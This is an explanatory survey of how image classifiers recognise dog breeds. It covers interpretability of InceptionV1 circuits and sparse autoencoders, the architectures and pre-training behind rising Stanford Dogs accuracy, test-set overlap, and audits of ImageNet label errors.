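### Dog heads facing left and right

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to work out what InceptionV1 computes from its weights. They called a group of connected features a circuit. One circuit spans four layers and responds to dogs' heads. In three of those layers it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, so a strong response in one suppresses the other. Units in the last layer have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

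Some invented numbers show what this arrangement achieves. Let *l* and *r* measure the evidence for a head facing left and for one facing right. The two pathways compute ReLU(*l* − *r*) and ReLU(*r* − *l*), and the final unit adds them:

| Picture | *l* | *r* | Left pathway | Right pathway | Final unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Head facing right | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
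| Jumble of eyes, fur and snouts | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A simpler detector could have added up the eyes, fur and snouts regardless of their arrangement, but it would also have responded to a jumble of those parts. The actual weights are consistent with a detector that takes arrangement into account. For example, units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. The final units also respond to left-facing and right-facing heads at different offsets, so that the snouts meet at the same point. The circuit therefore removes a source of nuisance variation, and a later layer can use the presence of a head without separate weights for each direction.

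The evidence for this reading comes partly from feature visualisation, in which a program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase one unit's response. Everything in the final image is there because it excites the unit, so the method establishes a causal link. These images can look very unnatural, so Olah and colleagues also checked which ImageNet photographs excited the unit most, and found dogs' heads there too. The weights provide a third kind of evidence, since they connect the head units to earlier units that detect parts of a head in the right positions.

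Olah and colleagues had stronger evidence for simpler units that detect curves. They tested these units on artificial curves, rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next began, and looked at how later layers used the responses. They also wrote weights by hand that closely imitated the original detectors. They considered some of these tests laborious for complex features such as heads. They did not edit the weights of the dog-head circuit to check the predicted effect, leaving that test to a later article. They also noted that information about parts of the head can reach the later detectors without passing through the left and right pathways.

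A detector for dogs' heads also gives little information about breed, since it should respond to both Pembroke and Cardigan corgis. Olah and colleagues attribute the network's many dog units to the need to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, which is plausible. But the circuit they describe explains how the network handles direction, not how it separates the two corgi breeds.

Some units respond to several unrelated things. One in layer 4e responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They also found a unit in layer 4c that responded only to cars. The next layer spread its output over several units that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has units. For example, if one unit normally responds to spaniels and another to terriers, a moderate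 response from both could mean a car. This works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

It is therefore unclear how far the readable units represent the whole network. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether networks consist of meaningful features. Sceptics suspect that apparent object detectors respond to simpler patterns that accompany the object. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) had already objected that interpreting visualisations is subjective, because it usually relies on the method's inventors inspecting the images by eye.

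### Separating mixed features with sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features as combinations of units, a natural response is to search for the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that does this. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe a standard version. It takes the list of responses **x** from one layer and computes a much longer list of features:

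**f** = ReLU(*W*₁(**x** − **b**₂) + **b**₁)

It then tries to rebuild the original responses from those features:

**x̂** = *W*₂**f** + **b**₂

Training adjusts the weights *W* and biases **b** to minimise ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λS*(**f**). The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, scaled by *λ*, penalises the use of many features at once. In the spaniel and terrier example, an autoencoder with three features could use one for spaniels, one for terriers and one for cars, which produce a moderate response in both units.

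This approach has revealed features in InceptionV1 that researchers missed when they studied single units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve detectors that fill gaps in the family Olah's team had described. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) applied the method to layers 4a to 4e, allowing 32 active features at a time. In layer 4b he found features for animals facing left and right, which fed into a common animal feature in 4c. The 4c feature fed into features in 4d for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. He traced these connections by removing a feature's contribution and looking for the largest change in the next layer.

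Bozoukov's sequence resembles the earlier dog-head circuit and extends it towards traits that could help identify a breed. But it includes only a few examples, and the names he gives the features are uncertain. He describes the common feature in 4c as a detector of animals' faces in one place and of animals near the bottom of the picture in another.

Other autoencoders have produced features that match breeds more directly, though in different kinds of network. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports separate features for dogs in general, dogs with their tongues out and pug faces. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained autoencoders on ten dog breeds and compared two ways of defining features. Both produced a feature that picked out the same breed, but the dogs picked out by the paper's proposed method also held their heads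 in the same position. The paper counts this as greater coherence. It may make the feature easier to describe, but a breed detector should ideally respond to the breed in any position.

A feature that responds to pugs may have no effect on whether the network answers "pug". *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a coherent set of photographs that strongly activate a feature does not establish that the feature influences the network's behaviour. Stevens and colleagues tested influence by changing one feature in **f**, rebuilding the layer's responses, adding back the original reconstruction error and running the rest of the network. When they altered features for birds' markings, the predicted species changed as expected. They used vision transformers, a newer design that divides the image into patches, but a corgi detector would need to pass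 the same kind of test. If the feature for pointed ears matters, suppressing it should reduce the gap between the Pembroke's and the Cardigan's logits.

Stevens and colleagues also show that a few well-chosen pictures can mislead about what a feature detects. In DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, they found a feature that responded to Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly were of lamps.

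*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to several types of model and described the features as valid and interpretable, but two studies from 2026 are more cautious. In one of them, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues note that an autoencoder may split one concept among several features, or merge two concepts that usually occur together. A feature can also match a trait only because the trait tends to appear with a certain background. They therefore made pairs of bird images that differ in a single attribute, such as a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off with it. Of the measures they evaluated, only their own two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger autoencoders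 matched the annotated traits better statistically but tended to respond less correctly to the controlled changes.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether features have meanings that can be put into words. They gave a language model written descriptions of squares from five images, along with a feature's response to each square, and had it propose a concept. The model then used that concept to predict the feature's responses to ten other images. No autoencoder had an average correlation above 0.43 between predicted and actual responses, although all of them reconstructed the original responses well. The common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this score or with one another.

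Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with 16 people on two features, "branches" and "water". Over 14 images, the people's scores and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.62, but with so few images the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The researchers add that a low score does not prove a feature meaningless, because the written descriptions leave out visual detail that the feature may depend on.

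## How did accuracy on dog breeds climb past 90 per cent?

In 2011 Khosla and colleagues reported the first scores on Stanford Dogs. They classified the photographs with hand-designed SIFT descriptors, and accuracy rose from 13.8 per cent with their smallest training set to 26.1 per cent with their largest. They had only 70 of the 120 classes ready, so the task was somewhat harder for later systems. By 2019 published scores had passed 93 per cent.

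Accuracy rose partly because networks improved, and much of the gain came from pre-training them on other photographs. Methods designed for look-alike classes also helped, though it is hard to say by how much. Some of the gain may not be real progress, because many networks had already trained on the test photographs.

### Deeper networks

Hand-designed systems kept improving for a while. *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization* (Sermanet, Frome and Real, 2014) lists three from 2012 and 2013 that scored 38.0, 45.6 and 50.1 per cent, averaged over the breeds. All three relied on a box around the dog in both training and testing. GoogLeNet scored 75.5 per cent without a box.

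The change had begun with AlexNet in 2012. It had eight layers of weights and used the same basic operations as earlier convolutional networks, but on a much larger scale. ImageNet supplied over a million labelled photographs, and graphics processors made it practical to train on them. AlexNet's training also used dropout, which switches off random features at each step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one combination.

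Later networks had more layers. VGG, from 2014, has up to 19 and uses only 3 × 3 filters. Two such filters in a row cover a 5 × 5 area, but need 2 × 9 = 18 weights for each pair of feature maps instead of 25, and allow an extra non-linearity in between. Wu and Chang (2026), in *QuIC*, trained four networks in the same way on photographs of 200 bird species. With average pooling, AlexNet scored 58.4 per cent. VGG with 16 layers brought most of the improvement, scoring 77.0, while GoogLeNet scored 78.4 and an 18-layer ResNet 78.8.

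Adding layers eventually makes training harder. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a further factor at each layer, and if each of 50 layers multiplied it by 0.9, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, would reach the first. ResNet (2015) avoids this with skip connections, which add a block's input *x* to the result of its convolutions, *F*(*x*):

*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*)

If *x* is a single number, the derivative of *y* is 1 + *F*′(*x*). Because of the 1, part of the gradient passes back through the block without the convolutions shrinking it. Training is also easier because the block only has to learn a correction to its input. If no correction is needed, *F*(*x*) can stay near zero.

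Anwar, Barnes and Petersson (2020), in *A Systematic Evaluation*, tested general-purpose networks on several fine-grained collections with the same training settings. These are some of their top-1 accuracies on Stanford Dogs and on the bird collection CUB-200-2011:

| Network | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| VGG, 19 layers | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 83.4% | 84.7% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 85.2% | 85.0% |
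| DenseNet, 161 layers | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 92.4% | 84.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 93.6% | 85.6% |

DenseNet passes each layer's output to all the later layers in the same block. The EfficientNet family increases depth, width and image size together. Moving from VGG to the 50-layer ResNet raised accuracy on dogs by 6.7 points, while tripling ResNet's depth added only 1.8. The EfficientNets were far ahead on dogs but not on birds, so better design alone is unlikely to explain their scores.

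### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Stanford Dogs has 12,000 training photographs, which is very few for a network with tens of millions of weights. Researchers therefore usually pre-train the network on a large collection, typically ImageNet, from which it learns filters for edges, textures and parts of objects. They then replace its final layer, which produces 1,000 logits, with one that produces 120, and continue training on the dog photographs.

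This second stage is called fine-tuning. The new layer is trained from scratch, while the earlier layers need only small adjustments. *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?* (Kriuk and Sobhy, 2026), for example, used a learning rate ten times higher for the new layer than for the rest of the network.

Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition*, measured how much pre-training helps with dogs. A network that started from random weights and trained only on Stanford Dogs reached 58.4 per cent accuracy. Pre-training it first on a version of ImageNet with the dogs removed raised accuracy by 22 points, to 80.6 per cent.

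More labelled photographs can partly make up for a lack of pre-training. Krause and colleagues used their classifier to pick promising photographs of each breed from Flickr, had three people check each one, and trained the classifier again on the enlarged set. Two rounds raised accuracy from 58.4 to 74.0 per cent without pre-training, but only from 80.6 to 82.1 per cent with it.

Larger networks may depend even more on pre-training. Anwar and colleagues tested this on 196 types of car, with 8,144 training photographs. Starting from random weights, the 50-layer ResNet scored 83.4 per cent and the 152-layer version only 36.9. They suggest that the deeper network had too many weights for so few photographs. After pre-training, the two scored 91.7 and 93.2 per cent respectively, so the extra depth helped here only with pre-training.

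### Learning breeds from a web search

Krause and colleagues also tested whether a breed classifier needs a carefully labelled training set. They searched Google Images for the names of 515 kinds of dog, including the 120 in Stanford Dogs, and labelled each result with the name they had searched for. Many of these labels were bound to be wrong, because a search for a breed can return a T-shirt with a dog's silhouette or a dog of another breed. The team's only correction for mistaken breeds was to discard any picture that appeared in the results for more than one name. They also removed pictures that closely resembled a test photograph.

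The network trained on web pictures of all 515 kinds and then of the 120 breeds, without using any of the 12,000 official training photographs. With a single crop of each test photograph, it scored 78.4 per cent on the Stanford Dogs test set, about 2 points below the 80.6 per cent from training on the official set. When the team averaged the network's predictions over 144 different crops of each test photograph, it scored 80.8 per cent, which is not comparable with the official set's single-crop score.

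Training on web pictures worked better for birds, giving 91.9 per cent accuracy with a single crop, against 84.4 per cent for the official training set. The bird collection has about 30 training photographs per species, compared with 100 per dog breed, so it left more room for improvement. The web search also covered nearly 11,000 bird species, which gave the network many more fine distinctions to learn from.

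Krause and colleagues suggest that web pictures of dogs may differ in style from the test photographs, or that some breed names may not match the dataset's classes exactly. Adding the official training set to the web pictures raised accuracy on dogs to 84.0 per cent with one crop and 85.9 per cent with 144 crops. This fits their explanation, although more labelled photographs would probably have helped anyway.

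Checking the labels by hand made surprisingly little difference. When the team cut the hand-checked collection to the size of the web collection, training on it gave 78.8 per cent accuracy, only 0.4 points more than training on the web collection. Wrong labels do less harm when they are scattered among many breeds, because the correct label is still the most common one for dogs of a given appearance.

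### Locating the parts

The first deep networks that located parts, like Liu and colleagues' earlier system, learned from parts that people had marked by hand. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a shift from about 2016 towards methods that need only the class label. These methods still use one component to find informative regions and another to classify them, but the first learns to find the regions without hand-marked parts.

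One approach uses the network's own filters. Some already respond to faces or legs, so a program can group similar filters and treat each group as a part detector. A later design adds a new 1 × 1 filter for each part and keeps only its strongest response anywhere in the picture. Because the class scores depend on that response, backpropagation can train the detector and the classifier together.

The survey lists widely varying scores for these methods on Stanford Dogs. A 2016 system that selected filters as part detectors scored 72.0 per cent, while a 2019 system by Ge and colleagues scored 93.9. Ge's system combined the features of several parts using a network that processes them in sequence. It also used photographs at least 800 pixels on the shorter side, which may explain some of its advantage.

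### Combining features by bilinear pooling

Average pooling records how strongly each feature appears in a photograph but not whether two features appear in the same place. For example, suppose a network has one channel for red colour and another for wiry texture, and each photograph has just two positions. Dog A is red and wiry at the first position and neither at the second. Dog B is red and smooth at the first position, and grey and wiry at the second.

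| | First position (red, wiry) | Second position (red, wiry) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Dog B | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The averages are identical, so no classifier that uses only these averages can tell the dogs apart. Bilinear pooling instead takes two feature vectors at each position, **a** and **b**, and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. The result is a grid called the outer product, **ab**ᵀ. The network then adds up the grids from all positions *p*:

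*B* = Σₚ **a**ₚ**b**ₚᵀ

The two vectors can come from separate networks or from the same one. If both are the (red, wiry) vector from the example, the sums are:

| | Red × red | Red × wiry | Wiry × red | Wiry × wiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle columns now separate the dogs, because they are positive only when red and wiry occur at the same position. As in average pooling, the location of that position does not matter.

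The drawback is the size of the grid, which has 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers when there are 512 channels. A final layer for 120 breeds then needs about 31 million weights instead of about 61,000. Anwar and colleagues list a bilinear network at 82.1 per cent on Stanford Dogs, slightly below the 83.4 per cent they obtained from an ordinary 50-layer ResNet. The bilinear network was a generation older, so the comparison is weak evidence about the pooling method.

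Wu and Chang propose an alternative that needs less computation: it averages each channel first and then scores pairs of averages. On birds, it raised the accuracy of the 16-layer VGG from 77.0 to 81.0 per cent and the 18-layer ResNet from 78.8 to 80.5. However, it can detect only that two features occur in the same picture, not that they occur in the same place, so it cannot distinguish the two dogs in the example, which have the same averages.

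### Zooming in by attention

In computer vision, attention means giving some parts of a picture more weight than others, or processing them in more detail. Sermanet and colleagues built an early attention system for recognising dog breeds. It first processes a small, blurry copy of the photograph to compute a point in the image. It then takes three square patches around that point, with sides equal to a quarter, a half and the whole of the photograph's shorter side. It resizes each patch to 96 × 96 pixels, so the smallest one shows the most detail, and uses the patches' features to compute the next point or, at the end, to predict the breed.

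The system received no information about where the dogs were, but the points it computed were usually on or near the face. When a photograph showed two dogs, the point often fell halfway between them. Using all three patch sizes, the system scored 76.3 per cent with one point and 76.8 with three, compared with 75.5 for GoogLeNet on the whole photograph. With three points, it scored 49.6 per cent using only the smallest patches and 70.7 using only the largest. Close-ups of the face were therefore much less informative on their own than a blurry view of the whole dog.

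RA-CNN (recurrent attention convolutional neural network, 2017) processes the whole photograph, then repeatedly selects a region, enlarges it and processes the enlarged version. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* lists its accuracy on Stanford Dogs as 87.3 per cent, more than 10 percentage points above what the ordinary 19-layer VGG scored in the tests by Anwar and colleagues. But RA-CNN contains three VGG networks of that size, so some of the gain may come from the additional weights and computation.

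The specialised methods in the survey that build on the 50-layer ResNet score between 84.8 and 88.9 per cent on dogs. That is about 1 to 6 points above the 83.4 per cent that Anwar and colleagues got from the plain version, although differences in training could account for some of the gain. These figures suggest a more moderate conclusion than Anwar and colleagues' broader argument that well-chosen ordinary networks can match or beat those designed for fine-grained classes. Pre-training made a much larger difference in Krause and colleagues' experiment.

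### Vision transformers and training without labels

A vision transformer divides the picture into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer compares every token with all the others to produce attention weights, then gives the token a weighted average of their information. If the comparisons with three patches give scores of 2, 0 and 0, the softmax function turns them into weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. An extra class token gathers information from all the patches and feeds the final classifier. Unlike a small convolutional filter, a transformer can combine information from an ear and a tail in its first layer. TransFG, a transformer designed for fine-grained classes, uses the attention weights to select the most informative patches.

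Transformers also made it common to pre-train without labels, which is called self-supervised learning because the training signal comes from the pictures themselves. DINOv2, released by Meta in 2023, learned mainly by comparing different crops of the same photograph. Two copies of the network process different crops, and training adjusts one copy to produce the same output as the other. The network therefore has to find properties that both crops share, such as the kind of animal, and ignore position and scale.

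Kriuk and Sobhy fine-tuned a small version of DINOv2 on Stanford Dogs. It scored 86.1 per cent with pictures 224 pixels wide and 87.4 per cent at 448 pixels. Both scores are below the best from 2019 and 2020, but Kriuk and Sobhy were running a controlled comparison of ways to process pictures and were not trying to set a record. They did not test larger versions of DINOv2 or its 2025 successor, DINOv3.

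### Why a closer look helped less with dogs

Larger pictures show more detail but require much more computation. Doubling the width quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the number of comparisons between them by 16. Kriuk and Sobhy therefore tested a foveated transformer, named after the fovea, the small area of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. It works in four steps:

1. The network processes the picture at 224 × 224 pixels, divided into 256 patches.
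2. The program picks the 64 patches to which the class token gives the most attention.
3. It replaces each of them with four finer patches from a version of the picture at 448 × 448 pixels.
4. The same network processes the resulting mixture of 192 coarse and 256 fine patches and names the class.

The second pass handles 448 patches, compared with 1,024 for the whole picture at full detail. Both passes together need 56 per cent as much computation. Kriuk and Sobhy compared this design with ordinary transformers on five collections and trained each main version twice. These are the average accuracies:

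| Collection | Whole picture, 336 pixels | Whole picture, 448 pixels | Foveated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 89.57% | 90.23% | 90.11% |
| NABirds (North American birds) | 89.95% | 90.61% | 90.89% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 89.69% | 90.74% | 91.43% |
| Stanford Cars | 94.11% | 94.20% | 94.46% |
| Stanford Dogs | 87.05% | 87.40% | 87.21% |

The fairest comparison is with the 336-pixel model, because the foveated model can match its computation by skipping the second pass for the photographs it already classifies most confidently. With equal computation, the foveated model gained 1.74 points on aircraft and 0.94 on North American birds. On dogs it gained 0.17, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.20 to 0.54, so there may have been no real gain.

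Kriuk and Sobhy suggest that a closer look helps when the distinguishing details are small and become clearer when enlarged, as can be the case with a bird's bill or an aircraft's engine. For the smallest third of subjects in NABirds, choosing patches by attention beat choosing them at random by 4.18 points.

However, the closer look mainly saved computation. Part of the foveated model's advantage came from a change in training that also rewarded a correct answer after the first pass. When Kriuk and Sobhy added this reward to an ordinary 448-pixel model, they found no difference in accuracy between the two models on four collections, and the foveated model was 0.53 points less accurate on aircraft.

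Even showing the whole picture in more detail raised accuracy on dogs only from 87.05 to 87.40 per cent, a difference of about 30 of the 8,580 test photographs, which was not statistically significant. Poor patch selection does not seem to explain the weak result, since 93 per cent of the chosen patches were on the dog.

Kriuk and Sobhy offer four possible explanations but did not test them:

- **Visible traits.** Build, proportions and coat may identify a breed without fine detail. The earlier finding that a blurry view of the whole dog was more useful than a sharp view of its face fits this explanation.
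- **Large subjects.** Dogs fill most of the frame, so they are already fairly clear at lower resolution. But cars fill slightly more of it and still gained 0.35 points.
- **Small originals.** Many ImageNet photographs have a modest resolution, and enlarging a small photograph adds pixels without adding detail.
- **Familiar pictures.** Meta assembled DINOv2's training data partly by searching for pictures similar to those in existing collections, including ImageNet. The network may therefore have learned a good deal about breeds before fine-tuning.

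Researchers could test the third explanation with a new set of high-resolution dog photographs. If a closer look improved accuracy on those, the size of the original photographs would be a likely cause.

### When the test photographs are also training photographs

Pre-training on the full ImageNet training set can inflate the reported scores, because that set includes the Stanford Dogs test photographs and their labels. Sermanet and colleagues removed these photographs and their own validation photographs, then pre-trained GoogLeNet again. Its accuracy fell by 3 per cent, to the 75.5 per cent they reported.

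Some of that fall may have come from training on fewer dog photographs, but the reduction was modest. ImageNet has at least 732 training photographs per class, or about 88,000 for the 120 breeds, and the team removed roughly 11,000. That left more than 75,000 labelled photographs of the same breeds, over six times as many as in the official training set.

A network can learn the breeds thoroughly during pre-training, even without the test photographs. In Sermanet and colleagues' attention system, the part that computed visual features had been trained only on ImageNet, and fine-tuning it on the Stanford Dogs training set did not improve the result. A score from a network pre-trained this way does not show how well the network can learn 120 breeds from 100 photographs of each.

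Krause and colleagues avoided both problems by removing all dog images from ImageNet before pre-training. They also checked their web pictures for near-duplicates of the test photographs, including resized or cropped copies. Their best score, 85.9 per cent, is therefore firmer evidence of generalisation than the higher scores that followed.

EfficientNet-B7's 93.6 per cent is harder to interpret because Anwar and colleagues started from ordinary ImageNet weights. EfficientNet-B7 beat DenseNet by 8.4 points on dogs but trailed it by 2.1 on birds. That would be consistent with it having retained more from ImageNet's many dog photographs, but its design may also suit dogs better. If it lost the same 3 points as GoogLeNet, it would still score just above 90 per cent, but it is a much larger network and may have memorised more of the test photographs.

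Scores may also fall on photographs from outside the benchmark. The 2013 fine-grained contest used Stanford Dogs for training but had a separate test set, and Sermanet and colleagues had heard that systems tended to score about 10 points lower on it. They describe this as anecdotal, and the contest photographs may simply have been harder.

Overlap can also inflate accuracy when labels are wrong. If ImageNet gives a test photograph the wrong breed, a network that has memorised the photograph may repeat the error, and the benchmark will count its answer as correct.

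## How often is the label itself wrong?

Published estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong range from at least 4 per cent to about 20 per cent, partly because auditors disagree about what counts as wrong. When a test label is wrong, a system scores a point for repeating the error but not for naming the right breed.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 dog photographs and 50 of the labels, or 5 per cent, name the wrong breed. A perfect classifier names the true breed every time but matches only 950 labels, so its measured accuracy is 95 per cent. The table compares it with two good but imperfect systems:

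| System | True breed named, 950 correctly labelled photographs | True breed named, 50 mislabelled photographs | Wrong labels repeated | Measured accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 950 | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 100% |
| A | 931 | 49 | 0 | 93.1% | 98.0% |
| B | 922 | 30 | 20 | 94.2% | 95.2% |

System A is actually 2.8 points better than B, but it scores 1.1 points lower on the test because B's answers match 20 of the wrong labels. B could learn to repeat such errors if the training labels contained them too, for instance if annotators had regularly accepted Norfolk terriers as Norwich terriers. It could not learn random errors, because nothing in the pictures would predict them.

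In general, the measured accuracy is (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels, *a* is the system's accuracy on correctly labelled photographs and *m* is the share of wrong labels it repeats. With *e* = 0.05, a system that loses one percentage point in *a* needs 19 more points in *m* to make up for it. Wrong labels are therefore likely to reverse the ranking of two systems only if the systems are already close. Any score above 95 per cent must come partly from repeated errors, and a system would have to repeat at least 10 of the 50 wrong labels to reach 96 per cent.

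### Audits of the labels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that ImageNet's annotators judged each proposed label in isolation, so they were unlikely to catch a search engine's mistakes. For example, an annotator shown a Norfolk terrier with the definition of the Norwich terrier may well accept the label.

For *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (2015), Van Horn, Branson and colleagues asked bird experts to check existing collections. The experts found at least 4 per cent of the labels wrong in both CUB-200-2011 and ImageNet. Van Horn and colleagues concluded that such errors are tolerable in a large enough training set, which fits Krause's later success with unchecked web pictures of dogs. But they considered an expert-checked test set necessary for measuring accuracy, and built one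 for birds, NABirds.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to choose which labels to check. It compared each label with the probabilities from a 50-layer ResNet and flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation photographs. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged photograph and chose the given label, the network's alternative, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error when fewer than three workers chose the given label alone, which gave 2,916 errors, or 5.8 per cent of the validation set. In 597 of these, however, most workers said that both labels fitted.

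The program also missed errors. Experts checked 1,000 photographs that it had not flagged and found a problem with 16 per cent of them, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true total closer to 20 per cent. But in more than half of these cases, both labels again fitted the photograph. Counting only photographs whose given label the experts rejected lowers the estimate to roughly 9 per cent.

Northcutt and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels change the ranking of 34 networks. Correcting the validation set left the order largely unchanged. However, the order nearly reversed on the 1,428 photographs for which workers agreed on a different label. NASNet, which had matched the original labels best, fell to 29th place on the corrected ones, and an 18-layer ResNet rose from last to first. One explanation is that large networks learn systematic labelling errors more thoroughly. The selection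 of photographs may also have contributed, since a 50-layer ResNet helped to pick them and supplied the alternative labels, which could favour similar networks. Such photographs made up only 2.9 per cent of the test once the unresolved ones were removed. The share would have to reach about 9 per cent before the 18-layer ResNet overtook the 50-layer one.

Error rates are higher for some animals that look alike. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) examined the 269 wildlife classes and found 12.3 per cent of the photographs mislabelled. Their study involved ecologists and covered 13,450 photographs, according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). The error rate was 15.5 per cent for classes that name a single species and 9.2 per cent for broader ones. In 16 classes, at least half of the photographs were mislabelled.

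Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, asked an expert to relabel four classes from the weasel family. The original label was correct for 68 per cent of the images labelled as minks, 44 per cent of those labelled as weasels and 32 per cent of those labelled as polecats. Of the 50 images labelled as black-footed ferrets, only one was correct, and 80 per cent showed domestic ferrets. The labels for dog breeds may be more accurate, because ImageNet's annotators were probably more familiar with dogs than with ferrets.

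Auditors also disagree with one another. Kisel and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the validation photographs had been checked by more than one earlier audit. The audits gave identical labels to only 33 per cent of the validation set, or somewhat more than half of the photographs checked more than once.

### Accepting more than one answer

Many disputed photographs show several objects. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had six models propose classes for each validation photograph, then paid crowd workers to judge the proposals, in order to collect all the acceptable labels.

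With such labels, researchers can calculate multi-label accuracy, the share of photographs for which the first guess is any label that reviewers accept. If *p*ᵢ is the first guess for photograph *i* and *L*ᵢ is its set of accepted labels, then for *n* photographs:

multi-label accuracy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*p*ᵢ ∈ *L*ᵢ]

The bracket is 1 when the guess is in the set and 0 otherwise. This measure no longer penalises a system for naming a different object in the image from the one the label names. It also gives credit for either of two names for the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". Unlike top-5 accuracy, it allows only one guess, so a system cannot score by listing every retriever breed.

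Accepting several labels for one photograph makes for a weaker test of breed recognition, because a system can be marked correct without identifying the dog. If a photograph shows a Norfolk terrier on a sofa, "studio couch" is an acceptable answer, even from a system that cannot recognise terriers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that on photographs with several accepted labels, the vision transformer EVA-02 gave an acceptable answer 91.1 per cent of the time but named the largest object only 58.8 per cent of the time. The problem is smaller on Stanford Dogs, where every possible answer is a kind of dog.

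The number of photographs that need several labels depends on how thoroughly reviewers look. Volkov and colleagues found more than one class in 33.3 per cent of the validation photographs, compared with 14.9 per cent in Beyer's labels. They first tried to mark every visible object, but stopped because some were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from context.

### When the network was right

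Multi-label accuracy still depends on people having reviewed which labels are correct. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a vision transformer with 3 billion weights on 20,000 validation photographs that Shankar and colleagues at Berkeley had already collected multiple labels for. Its multi-label accuracy was 96.3 per cent, and it made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewers examined all of them, discussed the cases they disagreed on, and then voted.

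In 298 of the 676 cases first counted as mistakes, or 44 per cent, the panel decided that the network's answer was correct, that the case was unclear or that the original label was wrong. This raised the network's accuracy to 97.9 per cent. The panel classed about 41 per cent of the other 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. Major mistakes were therefore about 23 per cent of the original 676. One minor mistake was the answer "Great Pyrenees" for a photograph labelled "kuvasz", another large white breed.

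The review could raise the network's score but not lower it, because the panel looked only at photographs on which the network and the accepted labels disagreed. If the network repeated a wrong label, the error went unnoticed. The reviewers also acknowledge that they are not experts on dogs. They relied heavily on the validation photographs to decide where one class ended and another began. If many photographs of a breed are mislabelled, reviewers using this method could accept the wrong dogs as examples of that breed.

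Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 of ImageNet's validation photographs have exact copies in the training set, each with a different label. Most of these photographs show either several objects or something from a group of look-alike classes, such as two similar dog breeds. If a photograph of one dog is labelled as two different breeds, at least one of the labels must be wrong.

### Relabelling the dogs

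For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Czech Technical University in Prague, annotators relabelled the ImageNet validation photographs of 625 classes. The team kept the dog breeds but left out most wildlife that only a specialist could identify. For 9.6 per cent of the photographs, the new labels did not include the original one, and another 4.3 per cent showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

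The new labels also contained errors. Annotators rechecked the photographs whose original label they had rejected, this time with anonymous suggestions that included answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about images. In about half of the difficult cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

Volkov and colleagues then extended the work to all 50,000 validation photographs. Their seven annotators had training but no specialist knowledge of the animals, although the team included dog enthusiasts. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong, including the 3.8 per cent of photographs that showed nothing from any ImageNet class. Volkov and colleagues did not publish a separate rate for dogs.

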